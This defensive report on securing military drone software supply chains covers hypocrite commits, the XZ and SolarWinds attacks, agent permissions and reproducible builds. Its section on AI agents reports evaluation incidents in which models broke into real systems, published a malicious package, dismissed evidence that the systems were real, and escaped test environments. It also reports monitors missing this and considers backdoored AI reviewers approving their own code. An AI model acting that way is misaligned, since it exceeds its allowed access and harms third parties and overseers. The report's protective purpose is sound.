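Those flaws resembled honest mistakes, but Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied something closer to sabotage in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* defines a hypocrite commit as a small patch that fixes a minor problem and creates a serious one. Wu and Lu concentrated on use-after-free bugs, in which a program releases memory and then goes on using it. Such a bug has three conditions: the code releases the memory, the code uses it, and the use comes after the release. Where two of these already exist, a patch of a few lines can supply the third.

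One of Wu and Lu's patches added an error message that included a device's name. Another part of the kernel, running at the same moment, might already have released the memory that held the device's details. The new line looks like an improvement, and a reviewer who sees only that line has little reason to think about the other part. Wu and Lu wrote search tools that found more than 5,000 places where a saboteur might try something similar. Within a week, one researcher had inspected 200 of them and prepared three patches.

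To estimate how often reviewers notice such bugs, Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from 2015 to 2020 that maintainers had either blocked in review or let into the kernel. The table shows the share that maintainers blocked.

| What made the bug hard to see | Caught in review |
|---|---|
| It depended on two parts of the program running at once | 19.4% |
| The program released the memory as a side effect | 36.3% |
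| The program referred to the same memory by two names | 38.4% |
| It was in code that runs only after an error | 42.0% |
| Comparison group | 56.6% |

These figures come from past bugs, not from the patches that Wu and Lu planted, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch sabotage. They are probably too high even for accidental bugs, because they leave out those that nobody has found yet. A saboteur would also choose the type of bug that reviewers miss most often. On the other hand, a kernel contributor whose patch is rejected can try again from a new email address, while an army engineer who keeps submitting patches with odd memory errors can be identified and has a supervisor.

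The planted patches are weaker evidence than they first appear. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (2020), Wu and Lu explain that they emailed three flawed patches, waited for a maintainer to reply that a patch looked good, then revealed the bug and supplied a correct fix. This implies that maintainers approved all three. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quoting the Linux news site LWN, reports instead that the researchers sent five patches from two false accounts, and that three of the patches contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because they had seen the bug. A rejection for another reason keeps the bug out, but an army cannot learn from it whether its reviewers can recognize sabotage.

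The study also caused a long dispute, because the maintainers had not agreed to take part. Wu and Lu had not asked the university's ethics board before they started, and the board later ruled that the work was not human research. In April 2021 a senior kernel developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned contributions from the whole university. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, volunteers then re-examined 435 of its past commits and found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they had been wrong to experiment on the community without its permission and to waste its effort.

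Some people thought the reaction was excessive. In the comments under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. Another replied that a senior manager authorizes those emails and that employees accept such monitoring as a condition of their job. An army could meet both conditions by getting a commander's approval and telling reviewers that such tests happen. It could then plant harmless sabotage in its own review queue and measure what the Minnesota study could not.

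Automated tools can help catch what reviewers miss. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, which looks for backdoors, hidden functions that give an attacker access through a secret input. In a backdoored version of vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, anyone who entered ":)" as the username got full control of the machine. Lily feeds a new version of a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs for ten minutes. For each input, it records which types of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm when an input causes a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce from the same input.

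In tests on 13 open-source projects, Lily caught 90% of backdoored commits and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe ones. For whole releases, which bundle many changes, it caught 83% and raised false alarms on 4.3%. The false-alarm rate matters because sabotage is rare. If one commit in 10,000 contains a backdoor, Lily would raise about 20 false alarms for each backdoored commit. An army could investigate that many, especially as Lily narrows each alarm down to a few lines. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms, and engineers would soon stop reading them.

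Lily would probably miss the code that shuts down the drone's motors. The tool varies a program's inputs, and unless the date is one of them, the four lines never run. Even if they ran, setting the motor speed to zero uses the same kind of request as setting it to any other value. Lily is better suited to ground-station software, where an intruder wants access, than to flight firmware, which a saboteur can exploit by issuing an ordinary command at the wrong time.

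### XZ Utils and the unreviewed package

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, avoided review more thoroughly than any hypocrite commit. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches for about two years, gradually took over work from the project's overstretched maintainer, and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor. It weakened the login checks of OpenSSH, the program administrators use to control computers remotely, on systems where OpenSSH loaded the XZ library. People discovered the backdoor through performance anomalies, as Kokkonis and colleagues note, before most systems had installed it.

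Kokkonis and colleagues describe the backdoor as embedded in the project's Git repository, and its main part was there, disguised as compressed test files. These looked normal because compression tools are tested on damaged and unusual files, and nobody can tell what such a file contains by reading it. But the files did nothing by themselves. The script that extracted the hidden code during the build was only in the release package, the archive that Jia Tan prepared for others to download, so someone who read every line of source in the repository would not have found it.

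Level 4 would have helped only a little. It would have required a second trusted person to approve Jia Tan's test files, and that person would have seen two plausible binary files. It would not have covered the release package, because SLSA's source rules apply to changes in the repository. Jia Tan was also a trusted person by then, and SLSA lets each organization decide whom to trust.

The same thing could happen to the drones if the ground station includes an outside component and a robot with a standing exception updates it automatically. The army's own repository would record a one-line change of version number. The army can build outside components from their public source, compare that source with the release package, and ask for an explanation of every file that appears only in the package. For its own firmware, it can forbid adding files between the reviewed commit and the build.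 Build scripts should also have no access to opaque test files, since a build rarely needs them.

### When AI writes most of the code

Review works only if people can read code about as fast as their colleagues produce it. Suppose ten engineers each write 200 lines of drone software a day, and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. With one reviewer per change, each engineer spends an hour a day reviewing. Now suppose each engineer runs AI agents that produce 2,000 lines a day, and the army requires two human reviewers for agent-written code. The ten engineers then have to read 40,000 lines a day between them, which would take each of them 20 hours. These figures are invented, but whatever the starting point, ten times the code and twice the reviewers means twenty times the reading. The engineers would have to skim, and a saboteur could rely on that to get malicious code past them.

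There is a good case for using an AI reviewer as a remedy. It can read every line with the same care at any hour, and it can reread a change ten times with a different question each time. The bugs that kernel maintainers missed most often depended on code elsewhere in the program, so a model that can search the whole program for other uses of the same memory has an advantage over a person looking at five changed lines. It can also supply the kind of prompt that helped human reviewers in the experiment with 146 participants. It has no friendship with the person submitting the change, which matters when that person has spent two years earning trust.

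If the same model writes and reviews the code, whatever misled it during writing may mislead it again during review. Two models from different companies may share training data and therefore make some of the same mistakes, so their approvals provide less assurance than two independent ones. An attacker who has planted a hidden trigger in a model could make it both write malicious code and approve it whenever a certain phrase appears in a comment. An attacker without access to the model could still write comments intended to persuade the reviewer that the code is safe.

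An insider with a copy of the AI reviewer's model can also test a hundred versions of the motor shutdown in private and submit one that passes. This wouldn't work with Bob, because he would remember the first attempt. The army could make such testing harder by keeping its choice of model and instructions secret and changing them often, but the engineers who run the pipeline would still know them.

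These objections mostly concern letting an AI approve changes. They are much weaker if the AI can only raise objections, because the army then still has the human review it would have had anyway if the model is fooled or compromised. The drawbacks are false alarms, and delay if a compromised model objects to an urgent fix, so a human needs the power to overrule it on the record. The September 2026 instruction's rule on human approval of critical AI-generated changes fits this division of work but does not solve the problem of volume. To solve it, the army has to keep critical code small, which it can do if weapon control has its own processor, and let agents change no more of that code in a week than two people can read.

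Human review could still weaken once the AI is in place, because a reviewer who sees "no problems found" above a 600-line change will be tempted to read it quickly. The army could have reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the AI's objections, then let them revise it. Reviewers would still benefit from the objections, and they would not see a clean result beforehand that could tempt them to skim.

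## Limiting what build servers and AI agents can do

After two people approve the altitude fix, servers build, test and package it, logging in to each service with their own accounts. Some pipelines now also include AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their own next step. The army can limit what each server's or agent's account can reach. More careful code review does not make these accounts safer, because the servers and agents act after the review or bypass it.

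### What a pipeline account can reach

A build job has to read the source code. It usually downloads outside components from one package store and uploads finished artifacts to another, and it may need secrets such as a test database password. If the same job produces the final package, it can also call the signing service, which applies the army's key. Teams often give one account all of these rights because a missing right makes the build fail, while an unnecessary one causes no obvious problem.

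A build server's account can have the power to get software signed without the approvals that several people are supposed to give. Suppose three officers must approve each drone release by pressing a button on a web page, which records each approval as a row in a database. The build server reads the rows, counts three approvals and calls the signing service with its own credential. The signing service doesn't check the officers' approvals itself, so an attacker who controls the build server can ignore the rows and request a signature directly.

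In March 2026, attackers nearly reached a signing job of this kind at OpenAI. They started with Axios, a free library that many programs use to make web requests. According to The Hacker News (2026), they hijacked the maintainer's account on npm, a public package store, and published two poisoned versions that installed a backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The poisoned versions were live for only a few hours, SecurityWeek reported, but in that time an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one.

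According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow helped sign the company's Mac applications and had access to the signing credentials. Anyone who stole those credentials could have signed their own program as OpenAI's. The company concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen them, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, and it found no altered software or misuse of the credentials. It still replaced its certificate, and Mac users had until May 8 to update their applications.

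OpenAI traced the exposure to two settings. The workflow identified a component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the hash of one exact commit. It also had no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would probably have kept the malicious version out. But a minimum age helps only if someone else discovers the attack before the wait ends, and the XZ backdoor went unnoticed for weeks. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the army would need a way to make exceptions, which an attacker might exploit by disguising malicious code as an urgent fix.

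### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The army can divide the work so that no job has every permission. In the drone program, a compile job might read the source and write to one folder. A test job would read that folder and write a report. A signing job would run no outside code and would only send the hash of an approved file to the signing service. If a poisoned package ran in the compile job, there would be no signing credentials there to steal.

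Each job needs its own identity for this to work. In its model of a secure pipeline, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends giving each pipeline a unique identity, separate from that of the person or system that starts it. Anyone reading the logs can then see which job changed a file and who or what started that job.

Separate identities do not stop the compile job from altering the firmware. It can add the motor shutdown without signing rights, because the signing job will sign any compiled output that passes the tests.

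Credentials that expire quickly are of little use to a thief. In the older arrangement, a job keeps a password that works for months, and anyone who finds it in a log file can use it. In the newer one, the build platform gives each job a signed statement when it starts, identifying it, for example, as job 4,812, building the drone firmware from the branch "main". The job sends the statement to the artifact repository, which checks the platform's signature and returns a token that works for ten minutes.

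An attacker inside the running job can still use the token during its ten-minute lifetime, which is long enough to upload a malicious file. If the attacker controls the source or the build script, every run also gives them a new token. Short lifetimes therefore help most against outsiders who copy credentials and use them later from somewhere else.

### Disposable builders without a network

Malicious code that gets into one job may remain on the server and infect a more valuable job later. A disposable builder prevents this because the platform creates a fresh virtual machine from a standard image for each job and destroys it when the job ends. If a poisoned test tool infects the machine that builds a maintenance screen, the infection is gone before anyone builds the weapon-control firmware.

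The standard image then becomes the best target, because a backdoor in it would reappear in every fresh machine. Caches are a less obvious weakness. Platforms often save time by reusing compiled pieces of a program in later jobs. If the maintenance-screen job can write to a cache that the firmware job reads, it can pass on a malicious piece even though the two jobs never share a machine. The army can give critical firmware its own cache, or none, and accept slower builds.

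Cutting the network connection during compilation limits the damage further. A separate job first downloads every component on a fixed list and checks each one against a recorded hash. The platform then disconnects the builder before compilation begins. A poisoned component cannot send secrets out or fetch more malicious code during compilation, and the engineers know exactly which files went into the build. NIST similarly recommends identifying components by hash and keeping copies in an internal repository.

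A list of hashes would have blocked the new Axios version from OpenAI's workflow, unless someone had already added that version to the list. In that case the malicious code would still have run. Without a network it could not have sent the signing credentials to anyone, but it could have altered the application that the workflow was about to sign. In the drone program, a component that can add the motor shutdown does not need to contact anyone, so the network rule protects less against sabotage than against theft.

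### Provenance that a job cannot forge

Even with these limits, the signing service must check where a file came from. SLSA, the industry project whose code review rules appeared earlier, recommends a provenance attestation for each artifact, a signed record of which source, tools and server produced it. SLSA argues against inferring a file's origin from how a team has configured its systems. A team could in theory set permissions so that only the official pipeline can upload to the artifact repository, and then trust every file in it, but SLSA says such configurations are almost impossible to get right.

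For the altitude fix, the attestation might record the hash of the finished firmware, the repository and exact commit, the build script, and the identity of the builder. SLSA's Build track has three levels, which differ mainly in how hard the record is to forge:

| Level | What the build platform provides | Who could forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A record of how the artifact was built | Anyone who can edit the record |
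| Build Level 2 | A record that a hosted platform creates and signs | A malicious job that manages to reach the platform's signing key |
| Build Level 3 | The same, with the key out of reach of build steps and each job isolated from the others | Someone who breaks into the platform or runs it |

Level 3 depends on the platform separating the build job from the system that signs its attestation. The job runs on a disposable machine, where it can execute any command in the build script. A separate control system starts the machine, records which commit it supplied, collects the output and signs the attestation. The attestation key never enters the disposable machine and is different from the key that drones trust. A malicious job therefore cannot change the repository or commit named in the attestation, although it can still produce malicious firmware.

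Before applying the army's key, the signing service can check that the firmware's hash matches the attestation, that an approved platform signed the attestation, and that two people reviewed the commit. In an attack on Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools, an intruder used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the product. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected source and build. But an attestation affects what the drones run only if a service checks it.

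A true record can also describe a harmful file, such as firmware in which Bob missed the motor shutdown. An artifact's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its components, so firmware that meets Level 3 could include a poisoned library from a project that meets no level. Level 3 does not require the army to cut off the build's network access, so that needs a separate rule.

The whole scheme also relies on the build platform. SLSA recommends trusting a small number of shared platforms, because hardening one takes a lot of manual work while checking its attestations is easy to automate. This is a good reason for the DoD to share platforms, since it could inspect a few much more thoroughly than one for each of its software factories. But an attacker who took over a shared platform could attach false records to the software of many weapons. The attackers who inserted malicious code into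 SolarWinds's network-management software controlled its build process, and only a rebuild on a machine they did not control could have exposed such a change.

### What AI agents have done with their access

A build script repeats the same steps, so engineers can work out in advance what it needs, but an AI agent chooses each action based on the result of the last one. If a test fails because a file is missing, the agent may look for the file elsewhere, request more access, or try a method that nobody thought to block.

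Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment published in September. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public versions.

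In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. At OpenAI, by contrast, an automated workflow had taken in a poisoned package rather than published one.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents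 and no attempt to hide anything, and considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

The setup error could also happen with a coding agent in the drone program, even though its job is not to hack anything. An engineer might tell the agent that it is working on a copy of the ground station when it is connected to the real one. That instruction would make the agent more likely to assume that a strange result is part of the test.

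Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the behavior. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught it reliably. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A network rule that blocks all uploads to public package stores is cruder than either kind of monitor, but an agent's reasoning cannot change what it blocks.

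Such a rule still has to withstand an agent that attacks it. Anthropic noted OpenAI's disclosure in July that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the weakly defended network AISI had used earlier in the year, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

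*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took over the network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A defended military network would be harder to take over. Even so, the army should not assume that an agent can reach only what its account permits. Where an agent that got through could do great harm, a physical gap or a one-way connection is safer than a firewall setting.

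An agent can also become dangerous if someone takes control of it. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned whom the engineer worked with. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers, and emptied five wallets of one currency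 within four minutes.

Binance later rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Credentials that expired within an hour might have made the attackers' nine-day wait harder, but the attackers could have kept collecting new ones while they controlled the developers' systems.

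An internal AI tool can give an intruder more access in this kind of break-in if it uses its own broad permissions for every user. Suppose a junior engineer can only read the ground station's source code, while the drone program's AI assistant can also change build scripts. Anyone who takes over the engineer's laptop can then ask the assistant to change a build script. The army can prevent this by allowing the assistant to do only what both it and the person asking have permission to do.

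### Official rules for agents' credentials

Harper reports that the DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on Accelerated Mission Software on August 31, 2026. The instruction requires DoD components to protect pipelines in proportion to the mission, and this rule reasonably extends to the accounts that agents use there. The rule alone does not settle whether an agent may merge code or call a signing service.

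NIST's civilian guidance, which does not bind weapons programs, is more detailed. It recommends that organizations list every AI component, give each one a managed identity, and allow it only the access its task requires. It identifies excessive agent privileges and tampering with an agent's instructions as risks. Under the guidance, automated controls in the release phase "should support, not replace, manual release authorization". NIST has so far demonstrated only AI tools that work under direct human supervision and do not deploy anything themselves. It has left agents that carry out many steps independently to a later phase of the project, so its advice on them has had less practical testing.

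The DoD is still building some of the systems that would enforce such rules. In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared computing, was looking for a company to prototype a department-wide system for managing identities and credentials (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Individual programs can manage their own accounts in the meantime.

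The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live in October, is meant to speed up the accreditation of vendors' software, and the Army plans to add advanced AI models to the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Those models need to read the software and file reports, but they don't need accounts that can grant accreditation.

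### The permissions of a bug-fixing agent

Suppose the army assigns an AI agent to fix bugs in the drones' flight firmware. Two people must approve every change to the main branch, and three officers approve each release after reading the test reports. The signing service signs any file that an authorized account sends, without checking provenance, and the ground stations automatically collect whatever it has signed. The table lists permissions that engineers might give the agent, each for a sensible reason.

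| Permission | Why the agent might have it | Could it release alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source and bug reports | To find the fault | No |
| Write to its own branch and propose changes | To submit a fix | No |
| Run tests on a disposable builder | To check the fix | No, if the builder has no secrets and no network |
| Merge changes into the main branch | To save reviewers' time | No, but the officers may approve code that nobody has read |
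| Edit tests and test reports | To add a test for the fault | No, but it can hide a fault from the officers |
| Read the shared store of secrets | To log in to test systems | **Yes**, if the store holds a signing credential |
| Change build scripts without review | To repair failed builds | **Yes**, if a job that runs them can request signatures |
| Replace files in the artifact repository | To remove a faulty build | **Yes**, if it can swap a file between approval and signing |
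| Call the signing service | To finish urgent fixes at night | **Yes** |
| Send settings files to drones | To try out a new battery limit | **Yes** for settings, if drones accept them unsigned |
| Change repository rules or account permissions | To fix its own access errors | **Yes**, because it can give itself any other right |

The agent needs only the top three to do its job. It can propose a new test the same way it proposes a code change, so that two people read each one. This slows fixes down, since one that the agent finishes at midnight waits until the reviewers arrive in the morning.

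Several permissions marked "No" can together be enough to cause a release. An agent that can both merge code and edit test reports could add the motor shutdown and give the officers a clean report. The officers would still press the button, but everything they knew about the change would come from the agent. Splitting the two permissions between two agents helps little if both run on the same model. The army therefore has to examine the combined permissions of all the agents that one attacker could control.

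An AI agent that can only propose changes may still be able to run commands on a build server, because many pipelines automatically build and test each proposal before anyone reads it. If a proposal includes a new build script, the builder runs that script with whatever access the builder has. Builders for unreviewed proposals should therefore hold no secrets and share no cache with the builders that make releases.

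Engineers should also test the permissions. Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access when they did, and a table of permissions can be wrong in the same way. Before the agent starts work, and after every change to the pipeline, an engineer can log in with the agent's account, try to merge a harmless change, replace a test file and request a signature, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

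## Rebuilding the software independently

An engineer can confirm that an agent's account cannot request a signature, but a permission test cannot rule out tampering on the build server, which needs permission to write the firmware. The army can check the server's output by compiling the same source on another machine and comparing the two files. This comparison can catch attacks like the one on SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors computer networks.

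### How the SolarWinds attackers changed a build

The attackers rehearsed. According to Krebs on Security (2021), an Orion update in October 2019 contained their modified test code, and by February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor, known as Sunburst. They did this with a program called Sunspot, which they had hidden on a SolarWinds build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how it worked:

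1. Every second, Sunspot checked whether MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's build program, was running.
2. If so, it read the program's instructions from memory to see whether the server was building Orion.
3. It compared the hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with the hash the attackers expected, probably to make sure that their version would fit.
4. It saved a copy of the original and put the backdoored version in its place before the compiler read it.
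5. When the build ended, it put the original back.

The attackers also switched off compiler warnings around the code they inserted, so nothing odd appeared in the build log. Much of Sunspot was designed to prevent failed builds, which would probably have led SolarWinds engineers to investigate.

SolarWinds then signed the backdoored software and sent it out as a normal update. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers sent further malware to only a few hundred of the affected customers. Code review could not have caught the backdoor, because the reviewers' copy of the source stayed clean. A provenance attestation could still have named the correct commit, because Sunspot altered the source after the server had fetched it.

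Suppose SolarWinds had run another build server under different administrators, and that honest builds of Orion always gave identical files:

1. Each server receives the hash of the reviewed commit and downloads the source from the repository itself.
2. Each compiles it with the same compiler version and settings.
3. Each hashes its result and sends the hash, signed with its own key, to the signing service.
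4. The infected server's file contains Sunburst and the clean server's file does not, so the hashes differ.
5. The signing service refuses to sign, and engineers compare the files piece by piece until they reach the extra code.

The separate download matters because the clean server might have compiled the backdoor too if it had copied its source code from the infected server's working folder during the build. The hashes would then have matched.

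The US Air Force already applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Under its manual, the independent verifiers should finish by recompiling the software and comparing the result bit for bit with what the developers delivered. The comparison can also save work when an update forces developers to rebuild critical software whose source has not changed. In that case, the Department of the Air Force asks them for evidence that the result is identical to the certified version. In the drone program, matching hashes would show that the altitude fix had left the weapon-control firmware unchanged.

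### Why honest builds differ

Comparing hashes from independent builds works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce an identical file. Most builds need deliberate changes to become reproducible. If one server compiles the flight firmware at 10:14 and another at 10:31, and the compiler writes the time into the file, the hashes will differ. An engineer can't tell from the hashes alone whether the files differ only in a timestamp or whether one contains code that shuts down the motor. If every release produced a mismatch, engineers would soon ignore mismatches.

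| Cause | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The compiler or packaging tool records when it ran | Give every tool the same fixed time, such as that of the commit |
| File order | Disks list the same files in different orders, and the tools join them in the order listed | Sort the list by name |
| Paths | Debugging information records the folder that held the source | Use the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler leave the path out |
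| Ownership | An archive records which user created each file | Set the owner to a fixed value |
| Randomness | A tool gives each build a random identifier | Calculate the identifier from the source |
| The machine itself | The file records the operating system version or the number of processor cores | Build in identical virtual machines, or hide these details |

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, looked for several of these causes in about 86,000 packages that had failed to rebuild identically. They found build dates in 14.8% of the packages, recorded environment settings in 2.2%, build identifiers in 2.2% and operating system details in 1.3%. Together the four causes explained only about a fifth of the failures. The other differences may also be harmless, but any difference that remains unexplained could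 conceal a backdoor.

An easier standard to meet is semantic reproducibility, which *They don't care about this* (2026) defines as identical behavior from files whose bytes may differ. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites a tool called daleq that records its reasons for treating two programs as equivalent, so that a person can check them. But this standard relies on a tool to determine which differences are harmless, and an attacker can look for harmful ones that it accepts. Comparing bytes rules out that mistake, so for the drones' weapon-control firmware, the army should insist on identical bytes and remove the causes of any differences one at a time.

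### How often rebuilding works

Volunteers and researchers have measured reproducibility in large collections of free software. The best current figures are for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) describes a service that tries to recreate each package Debian distributes exactly, under the recorded build conditions. An older service, run by the Reproducible Builds project, deliberately varies the conditions as a stress test. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) argues that the newer measurement is the one that matters to users, because it covers the files they run.

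Malka and colleagues studied Nix, a system that builds each package from an exact list of inputs. They rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection and compared the results with the files Nix's servers had produced at the time. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) tested build instructions for containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

| Software | Test | Identical |
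|---|---|---|
| Debian 14 (in development), packages for PC processors, May 2026 | Recreate the distributed file | 97.2% |
| Debian 14, packages that run on any processor, May 2026 | Recreate the distributed file | 98.3% |
| Debian 13, packages for PC processors, May 2026 | Recreate the distributed file | 95.6% |
| Debian 13, security updates for PC processors, May 2026 | Recreate the distributed file | 82.7% |
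| Debian 14, packages for PC processors, mid-2026 | Build under varied conditions | 95.4% |
| Nix, snapshots from 2017 to 2023 | Recreate the historical file | 69% to 91% |
| Container recipes, February 2026 | Build twice without changes | 2.7% |

The figure for security updates is based on few packages, with failures in only 15 sources. The container result is more worrying, because armed forces may well deliver ground-station software in containers. Even after the researchers hardened the build process and ignored details such as file dates, 78.7% of the recipes produced images with different contents.

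One change to a shared tool can stop many packages from rebuilding identically. In June 2020, the share of Nix's Python packages that rebuilt identically fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%, because an update to an installation tool changed how the tool compiled them. By April 2023 the share had risen to 98%. An army that updates its compiler should therefore rebuild an old release with both the old and new compilers before relying on the new one.

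Flight firmware ought to be easier to reproduce than any of these collections, because one team writes it for one type of drone, with tools that the army chooses. Debian's volunteers have to deal with tens of thousands of programs by strangers. Even so, since May 2026 Debian's software has kept out new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible, though maintainers can ask for exceptions (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Levsen considers reaching 100% a political decision, not a technical problem. An army could make that decision with a single order not to sign any firmware that two servers cannot reproduce.

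### When rebuilders disagree

With only two servers, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which server is at fault. More rebuilders help locate the fault and make voting possible. docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0* describes an experimental tool that uses such voting for Debian users. Each user chooses which rebuilders to trust and how many must confirm a package before the computer installs it. The announcement, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025), states the rule as "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders". Because some important packages, such as the Linux kernel, were not yet reproducible, the tool also has a list of packages to trust blindly, which an attacker would prefer to target.

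A higher threshold makes it harder to get a malicious file accepted but easier to block a good one. If *n* rebuilders vote and *m* must agree, an attacker needs to control *m* of them to get a malicious file accepted and *n* − *m* + 1 to block a good one. With three rebuilders and a threshold of two, either attack requires two machines. With a threshold of three, a malicious file requires all three, but a single compromised or broken machine can stop every update.

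These numbers mean little if the rebuilders share a weakness. Suppose each of three machines has a 1 in 100 chance of being under an attacker's control. If the chances are independent, the chance that the attacker controls all three is 1 in a million. If the machines start from the same standard image, and that image is the attacker's most likely way in, the chance stays close to 1 in 100. Three machines also give no more protection than one against an AI agent with administrator rights on all of them. The army should give the rebuilders different administrators and networks, and different operating systems as far as the compiler allows.

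Officers who approve a weapon's firmware should not automatically accept the result that most rebuild servers produce. That rule suits a Debian user, who installs hundreds of packages and can't investigate every failed rebuild. If the build is reproducible, all uncompromised servers produce the same files, so a single server with a different result may be the only one that hasn't been compromised. The approvers should hold the release, have engineers rebuild it on a fresh machine and compare the files piece by piece, and treat the mismatch as a break-in until they find an innocent cause. If the fix is too urgent to wait, a named commander could accept the risk on the record.

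A drone cannot rebuild its own firmware or investigate a mismatch, but it can use public keys it already holds to check that, for example, three rebuilders have signed the same hash. If a signature is missing or covers a different hash, the drone should keep its current version and report the refusal to the ground station. This check protects the fleet even if an attacker takes over the service that applies the army's main signature.

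Someone also has to collect the rebuilders' results. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system in which independent Nix users sign reports of what they built and which hash they got. It has gathered more than 150,000 reports, but all go through one central server. That server cannot forge a rebuilder's signature, but whoever controls it could withhold a report that shows a different hash. An approver should therefore count a missing report as a disagreement.

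### When the compiler is the attacker

All the rebuilders so far use the same compiler. If that compiler inserts the motor shutdown, every server produces the same malicious firmware and the vote is unanimous.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and it usually compiles its own next version. Thompson modified one so that it added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source, it added both malicious changes to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source, because the compiled compiler would keep adding the changes to each new version. Thompson had read about the possibility in an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

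If a compiler hides malicious code, rebuilding it with itself won't expose that code, because the compiler reproduces it exactly. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, published in 2005 and extended in a 2009 dissertation, addresses this by using a second, unrelated compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler program, *s* its published source, and T another compiler that can handle *s*. A(*s*) is the program that A produces from *s*.

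1. Compute A(*s*) and check that it is identical to A. If it is not, A does not reproduce itself, and the engineers must find out why before they continue.
2. Compute B = T(*s*). This is a new version of the compiler, built by the unrelated one.
3. Compute C = B(*s*), using the new version to compile the same source again.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B and A normally have different bytes, because T translates source into machine code in its own way. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they behave the same and must produce the same output when they compile *s*, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's tricks and T does not, B and C are clean, so C differs from A and the comparison fails.

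The method depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler gives the same output every time it compiles the same source.
- T translates *s* correctly and does not contain a trick aimed at it. T may have other faults.
- The computers that run the steps, and the program that compares the files, are honest.
- The engineers have the complete source of A.

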